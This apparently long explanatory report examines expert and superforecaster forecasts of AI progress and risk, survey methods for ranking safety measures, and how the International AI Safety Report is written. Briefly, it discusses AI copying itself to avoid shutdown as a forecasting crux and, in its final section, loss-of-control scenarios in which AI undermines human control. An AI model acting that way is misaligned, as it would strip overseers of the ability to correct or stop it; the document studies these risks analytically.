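LEAP also got high figures when it set a low threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to arise from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The death threshold is much lower than the damage threshold, because a bus crash can kill 50 people, while $100 billion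 is the cost of a major hurricane, so the 62% is mostly a forecast of events with fairly small death tolls.

In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the models had already been released and the question covered only first releases. Forecasting questions need criteria this exact, but many readers would call the suspension a restriction on safety grounds, so anyone who quotes the forecast should also quote its criteria.

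### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even specialists can misdescribe a forecast, as LEAP's first report did. The first questionnaire described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow. In November 2025 the institute misreported the 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress.

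Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed that the question asked for a share of votes, not a probability. A writer using the name titotal then worked through the consequences and persuaded the institute to reword the report and its online summary, which it had done by early December. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference matters even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panellist expects 90% of colleagues to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 10% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The expected share of votes is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, which is above the panellist's own 20%. A colleague who is certain that progress will be middling, and that 26% of the panel will wrongly choose the rapid scenario, would give the same answer. Nobody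 can recover either person's view of AI from the 26%. Some respondents also misread the question, and one superforecaster later admitted to answering the simpler one.

The institute used the complicated wording because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote of the panel at least gives a result to score the forecasts against. Titotal suggested asking for the plain probability as well, and using a separate question for scoring. In its eighth wave, LEAP partly solved the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer is a real probability, though it still mixes respondents' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about their colleagues.

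### Experts against superforecasters

Before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts knew the subjects, while the superforecasters had a record of accuracy over short periods. Participants forecast alone and in teams, and the tournament rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

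After months of argument, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

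| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

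Individual forecasters in both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But they didn't beat two formulas that need no expertise, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such formulas. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the formula that extends the trend.

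### Eight weeks of debate

The two sides in the tournament may not have listened to each other properly. To test this, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and gave them eight weeks in April and May 2023 to discuss their disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the 11 who thought the danger small "skeptics" and the other 11 "concerned". Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. All the concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

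Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI from politicians and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments.

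The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The two sides also largely agreed on how capable AI will become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

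The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

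The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that events will settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator will find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

Combining these answers would mislead readers. The mean of 0.12% and 20% is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, but hardly anyone in the project believed either average. It is more honest to publish 0.12% and 20% separately and explain the difference.

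### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts about nearer events can be scored, and mathematics has provided a test. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems with a reward of $1 million each. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts estimated how likely AI was to solve one of them or help substantially in doing so. The median answer for 2040 was 60%. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and a quarter said 81% or more.

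About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI had put thousands of AI agents to work on the question, according to Conover's *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026). Mathematicians have since argued over who deserves the credit, but the dispute doesn't affect the forecast, which also covered substantial help from AI.

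The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier rule, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| Forecast | Score now that the event has happened | Score if it had not happened by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 | 0.09 |
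| 60% | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 81% | (0.81 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.66 |

Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 60% and reports 60% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.40, which is worse. Some organisations now convert Brier scores to a scale on which 50% represents guessing and 100% represents perfect foresight. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the conversion leaves the rankings unchanged.

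One event is weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. Someone who gives events a 30% chance expects three in ten of them to happen, so one happening doesn't prove that forecaster wrong. Suppose a reader trusted the 30% and 81% forecasters equally before the event. The second forecaster thought it 2.7 times as likely as the first did, so the reader should now split that trust 73 to 27 in the second's favor. If ten unrelated events with the same forecasts had all happened, the ratio would be more than 20,000 to 1.

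The Brier score also ignores timing here, because a proof in 2039 would have received the same score as one in 2026. Forecasts with shorter deadlines reveal the timing error. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

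### The record on AI progress

Other forecasts were also too slow. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader cautioned that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

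Todd himself forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most LEAP forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability, and it reached that level in April.

These misses aren't independent. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. A forecaster who guessed wrong about whether it would last would have predicted too little progress on every test. Ten such misses may therefore be little better evidence of a forecaster's judgement than one or two.

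A group who expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it, so they don't represent experts in general. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

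| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its rating of cybersecurity risk from low to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
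| OpenAI raises its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating of risk from autonomous models from low to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The group was close on two of the five tests, and its forecasts for the other three were a mix of too high and too low. It was much less accurate about revenue and public concern. On the three risk ratings, its median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the group's accuracy, but the largest error was on the most dangerous subject, because many forecasters doubted that AI could give novices real help with such weapons.

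### From capability to harm

Even those ratings measure what a company thinks its models could do, not the injuries or losses they have caused. The record on actual harm is still very short. The tournament offers an indirect test, since its participants forecast both near-term events and long-term risks. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to give higher or lower estimates of the danger, that would have been a reason to prefer those estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on near-term events and their estimates of long-term risk.

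Accurate forecasts of AI capabilities may not show whose estimates of catastrophe are better, because people who agree about capabilities can disagree about what happens next. In the debate between sceptics and concerned experts, both sides were about 90% sure that very powerful AI will arrive this century, yet their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. For harm to occur, someone must also misuse the AI, or it must go wrong, and then the defences must fail. Suppose two people both give a 90% chance that a dangerous capability will exist. If one gives a 20% chance to a serious attempt to misuse it and a 1% chance to the defences then failing, the overall chance of harm is 0.18%. If the other gives 50% and 45% to those steps, it is about 20%.

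Todd points out that most forecasters who underestimated progress in AI capabilities still correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Forecasters' general accuracy does not guarantee that they are right about AI risk. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that about a million settled forecasts on four public platforms matched the frequency of events well across 12 subjects, but were consistently biased in some highly consequential areas. Using AI forecasters does not avoid this problem. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their median was 6%, three times the LEAP experts' figure, and their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI forecasters now equal or beat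 the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to unusual ones.

Events will not settle the largest disagreements soon. LEAP's forecast for such a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.3%, and a pessimist's is 10%. If 2030 passes without one, a reader who had trusted both forecasts equally should favour LEAP's by only about 53 to 47.

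The errors about capabilities still matter because LEAP's experts think the danger depends on the speed of progress. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A regulator who accepts their reasoning but thinks they have again underestimated AI should plan with a figure closer to 10% than to their overall 5%.

Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harms can be checked sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion respectively by 2031. Reported losses depend on how many victims come forward, and not every fraud involves AI. But new figures come out every year, so comparing them with the forecasts can show within a few years which panellists are good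 at predicting at least this ordinary kind of harm.

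## Asking experts which measures would work

A government that accepts a forecast of rising cybercrime losses still has to decide how to respond. The largest risk isn't always the best one to tackle first. Suppose $10 million could cut the chance of one catastrophe from 10% to 9%, or the chance of an equally bad one from 5% to 2%. The money would do more good if spent on the smaller risk. Officials therefore need to know how much each measure would reduce harm, whether anyone can carry it out, and what it would cost. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts how far unspecified mitigations would lower each risk, but not which mitigations work. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classifies measures that others have proposed, without assessing their effectiveness, cost or effects on one another.

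Experts' answers about measures depend more on their values and interests than their answers about risks do. Two experts may agree that compulsory audits would delay new medical software by six months and prevent one serious accident a decade, yet disagree about whether to require them. Experts may also have a financial interest in the answer, since auditors gain business from compulsory audits and developers pay for them.

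### Fifty practices and hardly any disagreement

In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 specialists how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Among the 51 who replied, an average of 85.2% supported each practice, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Seven practices tied at 98% support, or all but one of the 51 respondents. They included testing for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. Because of the tie, these figures don't help a legislator who can impose only three requirements choose among the seven.

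Even if all 41 people who didn't reply opposed third-party audits, 54% of the 92 invited would still support them, so non-response doesn't explain the result. How those 92 were chosen is a more likely explanation. Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, which someone who considers AGI a marketing term would rarely have. The researchers also acknowledge that their list probably favoured people they knew.

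The agree-or-disagree format also favoured agreement. Respondents judged each statement on its own, so they could support one practice without giving up another. Every statement recommended a precaution, so any habit of agreeing would have raised support for all of them. The wording also left the hardest decisions open. The statements recommended, for example, that companies set "appropriate" safety restrictions and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. An expert who would pause at the first warning sign could strongly agree, and so could one who would wait for proof that a model can help build a weapon.

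Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they call this "a feature, not a bug" because broad support gives later, more detailed work a foundation. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide which topics a standard should cover, but the agreement doesn't show that the same experts would accept any particular text for that standard.

The averages also hide differences between company staff and academics. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff agreed more strongly with the practices on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16), perhaps because their companies already followed some of them. But company staff preferred scrutiny by researchers from rival companies (1.2) to notifying a government before releasing a powerful model (0.5). Academics had the opposite preference (0.3 and 1.5). Differences on single statements could be due to chance, since the survey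 included only 25 company staff and 13 academics. Still, a regulator should check for such reversals before treating an average as the view of the whole field.

### What experts assume when they rate effectiveness

A year later, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts whether measures would work, rather than whether companies should adopt them. In August 2024, 76 of 303 invited experts rated how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The survey concerned models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the answers are evidence of what experts thought in 2024. Uuk and colleagues recommended eight measures and hoped to inform the EU's code of practice.

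| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, from lowest to highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar company structures | 59–79% |
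| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

These percentages describe ideal conditions. The organisers told respondents to assume that each measure was required by law, carried out well by companies and supervised by a capable regulator. This isolates the merits of each measure but leaves out problems that often decide whether a law succeeds. Suppose a measure would cut a risk by 40% if carried out well, but has a 25% chance of being carried out well and would otherwise have no effect. Its expected benefit is a 10% cut, so a simpler measure that reliably cuts the risk by 15% is better. Uuk and colleagues warn that the survey may have overestimated practical impact, and that a high percentage doesn't mean experts want the measure adopted, since the survey did not fully consider costs.

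The findings on feasibility are weaker than they look. Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts thought each measure technically feasible, but the survey had no separate feasibility scale. Respondents could tick "not feasible" instead of rating a measure's effectiveness, and the 91% seems to include everyone who chose another answer, even "I don't know". Only 24 experts commented on feasibility, and some of them doubted that anyone can yet predict a model's risks before training it.

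The survey also asked each expert to pick the combination of ten measures, out of 27, that would reduce the risks most. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits. A measure made the list of eight if more than 40% of the experts included it in their combination and more than half agreed that it would be effective against each of the four risks. The 40% threshold is barely above the 37% that random picking would produce on average. With 76 respondents, chance alone could move a measure's share by about 11 percentage points either way, so audits stand out clearly but a measure on 41% would not. If each expert had chosen only three measures, the random share would have been 11%, and real favourites would have been easier to see.

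Uuk and colleagues counted how often each measure appeared, so their counts don't show which measures experts combined. If half the experts pair audits with incident reporting and the other half pair whistleblower protection with halting limits, all four measures get the same count. A regulator using those counts could then pair audits with halting limits, a combination none of the experts proposed.

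Experts rated third-party audits and risk assessments highly in both 2023 and 2024, but the two surveys are not fully independent. Uuk and colleagues took many of the measures in the 2024 survey from the 2023 list, and at least three people answered both surveys. Only about 12% of the industry experts invited in 2024 completed the survey, compared with 28% of everyone else, so it provides little evidence of how the measures would work inside a company.

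### Important, affordable or both

In some surveys, experts judge what a given amount of money could achieve. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers about 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 people invited rated at least one area. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The second, on "tractability", was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The organisers ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

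| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Experts who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

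The first area on the list ranked highest overall based on ratings from three or four people. If one of the three who rated its importance had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have dropped to third place, or with a 3, to sixth. Detecting hidden abilities ranked sixth, but its score is much more reliable because 16 people rated it. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank.

Asking the two questions separately was useful, because a survey that asked only about "priorities" would have left each expert to imagine a different budget. Experts considered access control more important than monitoring agents, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much on access control. A government with $500 million might reasonably put it first, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for such areas.

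All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but it is weak evidence because they recruited many of the experts for having written key papers in these areas, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. In effect, they asked researchers whether more money for their own field would help. Organisers could test for this bias by having each expert also rate a neighbouring field and comparing insiders' scores with outsiders'.

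A more recent exercise produced very different rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants scored possible priorities for importance, and seven other experts assessed how hard each would be to carry out. The paper gives a top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for difficulty and how much work is already under way. Only two items appear on both lists: sharing information about threats and incidents, and managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, and an online collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

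Specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method could favour this kind of commercial interest. Other organisers should do the same. But reviewers can't tell which priorities would have ranked highest if people without a commercial interest had designed the workshop.

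### Mapping positions with a policy Delphi

When experts disagree because they want different things, pressing them towards consensus can hide the disagreement that politicians need to know about. Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi for such cases in 1970. It maps the positions people hold and the assumptions behind them, whereas an ordinary Delphi study is meant to produce a group judgement. Organisers recruit people with different interests, ask them to rate each option on separate scales, such as desirability and feasibility, and collect their reasons. An even split is a useful result if the organisers can explain it.

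In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used this method to study European AI policy. They invited 203 experts to two rounds between April and June 2024, and 29 took part in at least one. Seven worked for the European Commission or Parliament, and three worked in industry. The table gives average scores on two scales from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Desirable | Likely |
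|---|---|---|
| Robust instruments of global AI governance will exist by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU will set up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| The EU's AI Office will become a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Governments will severely restrict larger AI models on safety grounds in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years | 1.67 | 4.18 |

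Ojanen and colleagues conclude that experts consider the most desirable policies unlikely. Asking only about desirability would have missed this. But "unlikely" is ambiguous. For citizen panels, for example, it can mean that the panels would not work or that politicians will not choose to create them. A minister who could create them needs to know which is meant, so organisers should ask "Would this work if a government tried it?" separately from "Will a government try it?"

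In the second round, respondents assessed what would keep EU rules up to date as AI changes. Sufficient resources for enforcement came first, with 84% calling them important, compared with 61% for the EU's preferred approach of defining AI without reference to particular technologies. On another question, 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Only one respondent in that round came from industry, so these results mainly reflect the views of academics, officials and campaigners.

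Ojanen and colleagues departed from the usual method in ways that limit what their study can explain. They gave participants only a general account of the first-round results and let new people join, so only 12 people answered both rounds. As a result, nobody can tell whether anyone changed position after reading an opponent's reasons. The organisers also measured consensus by adding together two neighbouring answers. They reported "high" consensus on whether governments would severely restrict larger models, although 41% said this was unlikely and another 41% were neutral.

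The panel was most divided over creating a new scientific body for AI, which the UN has since done. The proposal's average score for importance was 3.42 out of 5, but the answers were more spread out than if equal numbers of experts had chosen each point on the scale. Some of the division may come from the question, which gave both an "Intergovernmental Panel for Climate Change for AI" and a "CERN for AI" as examples. The first would review research and the second would carry it out, so an expert could want one and oppose the other.

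In the first round, 21 experts also ranked five aspects of AI governance from 1 (most important) to 5, and they showed almost no agreement on the order. With no common order, each aspect's ranks would add up to about 63, and the actual totals ran from 59 to 66. Kendall's *W* is about 0.006 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1. Citizen participation came last, which Ojanen and colleagues suggest may reflect doubts about its feasibility, but the totals were so close that its position means very little. Some experts also said that they found the ranking questions difficult and considered many of the options equal, and the organisers dropped such questions from the second round.

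### Making experts choose

An invented example shows what approval ratings can miss. A regulator asks ten experts to rate four measures, and all ten approve of all four. Each measure gets five ratings of 4 and five of 5, so the averages tie at 4.5. The regulator then gives each expert 100 points to divide according to how much each measure would reduce risk. Six experts divide their points one way and four another.

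| Measure | Approval | Average rating | Points from each of the six | Points from each of the four | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 100% | 4.5 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Incident reporting | 100% | 4.5 | 30 | 40 | 34 |
| Whistleblower protection | 100% | 4.5 | 10 | 45 | 24 |
| Published risk statements | 100% | 4.5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

All ten experts approve of published risk statements, but almost none think they would achieve much. Audits rank first because six experts strongly favour them, ahead of incident reporting, which has solid support from all ten.

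The points don't take cost into account. Suppose audits would cost $6 million a year, the other three measures would cost $2 million each, and the regulator has $6 million. Audits are worth 40 points and the other three together are worth 60. If the points reflect real reductions in risk and the measures' effects can be added together, the regulator should fund the other three instead of audits, even though audits are the experts' favourite.

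Experiments outside AI suggest that fixed budgets give more informative answers than ratings. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten randomly assigned Americans to answer policy questions in different formats. One was quadratic voting, in which people buy votes for or against each option from a fixed budget, and each extra vote on the same option costs more (one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 in total and three cost 9). This method was better than agree-or-disagree questions at identifying people who cared enough about an issue to act on their opinion. Adding a question about how important the issue was to them also helped, though less consistently. The Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found that quadratic voting matched people's donations better than ratings did. The lab's preliminary results suggest that a fixed budget with a constant price per vote works about as well, so a regulator can probably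 use the simpler version.

Experts can judge a long list of options by comparing two at a time. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021) used this method for policy statements after earlier research found that rating scales barely separated them. The 50 practices in the 2023 survey would make 1,225 pairs, too many for one person. If each of the 51 respondents had judged 24 pairs, the organisers would have had about one judgement per pair and about 49 comparisons for each practice. A practice that won 80% of its comparisons would clearly rank above one that won 50%, but 80% and 75% would be too close to rank clearly.

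Respondents can also add options while such a survey is running, as *Wiki surveys* (2012) describes, and later respondents compare the new options with the old ones. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues' respondents suggested 50 more practices, but nobody else could rate them. Paired comparisons can't show whether the winning option would work, because one of two useless measures still has to win. Organisers therefore still need to ask how much each measure would reduce harm.

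Budget and comparison questions show which measures experts favour, but not whether those measures work. To test that, a regulator could ask a forecasting panel how many serious AI incidents a country will have in the next two years with compulsory audits, and how many without them. The regulator can check only one of the two forecasts for each country, depending on whether it adopts audits, but can check both kinds if some countries adopt audits and others don't.

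## Writing a joint report when the authors disagree

A survey can include fifty conflicting answers, but an assessment report needs a single text, so somebody must settle the wording when its authors disagree. For the International AI Safety Report, that person is the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner.

### Who settles the wording

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 wanted a shared account of the scientific evidence on the safety of advanced AI, and the British government commissioned Bengio to lead it as chair. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the procedure. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. A secretariat, based in what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, handles recruitment and collects comments. Each participating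 government or international organisation nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which should meet at least twice per report to comment on drafts. The chair makes the final decisions on scope, writers and content, including individual phrases.

The rules also forbid policy recommendations. This removes many disputes about values, since an expert who wants to ban larger models and one who opposes all regulation can accept the same account of a laboratory test. Some value judgements remain, because somebody has to decide which harms deserve a chapter.

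When panel members disagree about a draft, the chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone accepts. If they fail, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules give this right to the nominees but not to the writers. They also require reports to state where experts agree, and where and why the wider expert community disagrees. They set no numerical test of agreement like the consensus criterion in a Delphi study.

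The chair's final say keeps the process quick and prevents any government from vetoing a sentence it finds inconvenient, but it also means the chair could, in principle, overrule every nominee at once. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the UN's panel instead note dissenting opinions and have an advisory council that could change the text by a two-thirds vote. On a council of 32, an amendment would need 22 votes, so up to ten members could be outvoted and no single member would have a veto.

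The dispute procedure formally covered only the first report. The UK government's web notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still mentioned the option of noting dissent. Bengio and colleagues don't mention it when they describe how they produced the 2026 edition, saying only that they considered reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". The 2024 interim report has a page headed "Differing views", but the 2026 contents list doesn't include one. Readers can't tell whether nobody objected or there was no way to record an objection.

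### The editions and their backers

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. It listed nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The two full reports also came out shortly before summits. In the time between those full reports, the team published two shorter "Key Updates", one on AI's capabilities and one on managing its risks.

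| Edition | Countries with a nominee | Organisations with a nominee |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 | EU, UN |
| First full report, January 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN |
| Second full report, February 2026 | 29 | EU, OECD, UN |

The United States is the missing country. It still had a nominee in July 2025, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The department did not respond when a journalist asked why. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so the decision could just as well reflect a general retreat from international bodies as an objection to the text. American scientists and companies stayed involved. Many of the writers work at American universities, and Anthropic,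 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts.

The report's writing team had 33 members besides the chair, and the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". In February 2026 the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) described the report as the work of over 100 independent experts, "backed by" the panel, which makes it easy to overestimate how many people stand behind it. The nominees are also not all independent of governments, since more than half of the 31 people named on the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* worked for governments or international organisations.

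The suggested citation for the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists nominees among the authors. Yet the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that its text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar disclaimer. Ministers therefore can't infer from a list of a hundred experts that all of them agree with a particular sentence.

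### Loss of control: six sources against four

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and others implausible, citing six works for the first view and four for the second.

This counts publications, not people, though readers might take it for a 60–40 split among researchers. It leaves out anyone who thinks the idea is too far-fetched to write about. Survey figures, such as those Grace and colleagues collected in 2023, would have helped, but the chapter gives none. It also doesn't define "plausible."

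The chapter is better at explaining why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. An official who knows that two advisers disagree only about the third condition can ask them about AI systems' access to power grids and bank accounts, without having to discuss the philosophy of machine goals.

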